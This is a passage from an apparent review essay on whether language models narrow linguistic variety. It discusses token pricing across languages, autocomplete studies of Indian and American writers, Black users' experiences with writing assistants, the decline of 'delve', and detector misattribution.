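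This puts speakers of other varieties at a disadvantage, and some of them pay more to use the models. Software splits rare words into more tokens than common ones. One widely used system splits the English word "tokenization" in two and its Irish equivalent in five. Companies often charge by the token, so the same request costs two to three times as much in most languages as in English. The higher price penalizes departing from a standard, but nobody imposes it to make Irish speakers switch to English. Platzgummer and colleagues also say it is too early to know whether models will reduce variation within a single language.

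For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. Some saw a model's autocomplete suggestions as they typed, often for pizza and Christmas. On average, Indians took 53% of their text from the suggestions and Americans took 42%. Sourati and colleagues report that the Indian essays became more like the American ones and lost references to local rituals and symbols.

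Indian writers gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, perhaps because the suggestions suited them less well. (Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks, 63.5% against 59.4%. But their test counted resampled copies of the data as new observations, and with about 260 tasks the gap could easily be chance.) Still, autocomplete doesn't mark a writer's own words as wrong, and participants ignored nearly 88% of the suggestions, usually by continuing to type.

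Assistants that revise a finished text come closer to normalizing judgment, because they mark passages and propose replacements. *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025) reports Black users' views of such tools. One participant said that after using Grammarly, "now you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person". Others felt that the tools "Americanized" their writing, and some feared that later generations who rely on AI might lose Black American culture. Another participant valued a tool that had helped her parents, whose first language is not English, build relationships with business vendors.

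This case involves a standard, a comparison and a correction, and users know how they compare with the standard. It is less clear whether they judge themselves by it, because several plainly rejected it, and people can adopt a style for business without thinking it better than their own. Schools and employers enforced the same standard long before language models. This supports Hua and Raley's claim about who has authority over language, which does not depend on narrowing.

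There is much less evidence that people measure themselves against habits peculiar to the models. In the game with mugs and cups, only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary, so most of them picked up its words without treating them as a standard. Doshi and Hauser's writers rated their own stories about the same whether or not they had access to AI. Hosanagar and Ahn's students expressed less pride in their stories when ChatGPT did everything, and one was "far from proud of" the result, which people would hardly say of a standard they had adopted. Liapis and Panagopoulos contrast such cases with Hacking's "looping effects", in which people change because an institution has classified them, which a model does not do when it suggests a phrase.

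People may respond to words that models overuse by avoiding them. After mid-2024, the use of "delve" in podcasts fell to about 35% below the expected level in the general sample. OpenAI's newer models use the word less, which could explain a return to the expected level but not a fall below it. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, and that such words may come to suggest low skill.

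AI detectors could strengthen that pressure. The detector that Contractor and Reyes used attributed 6.6% of the text to AI even among students who were forbidden to use AI. Some of them may have broken the rule, but others may just write in a style that resembles AI text. If their teachers trusted the detector, those students would have a reason to change their own style.
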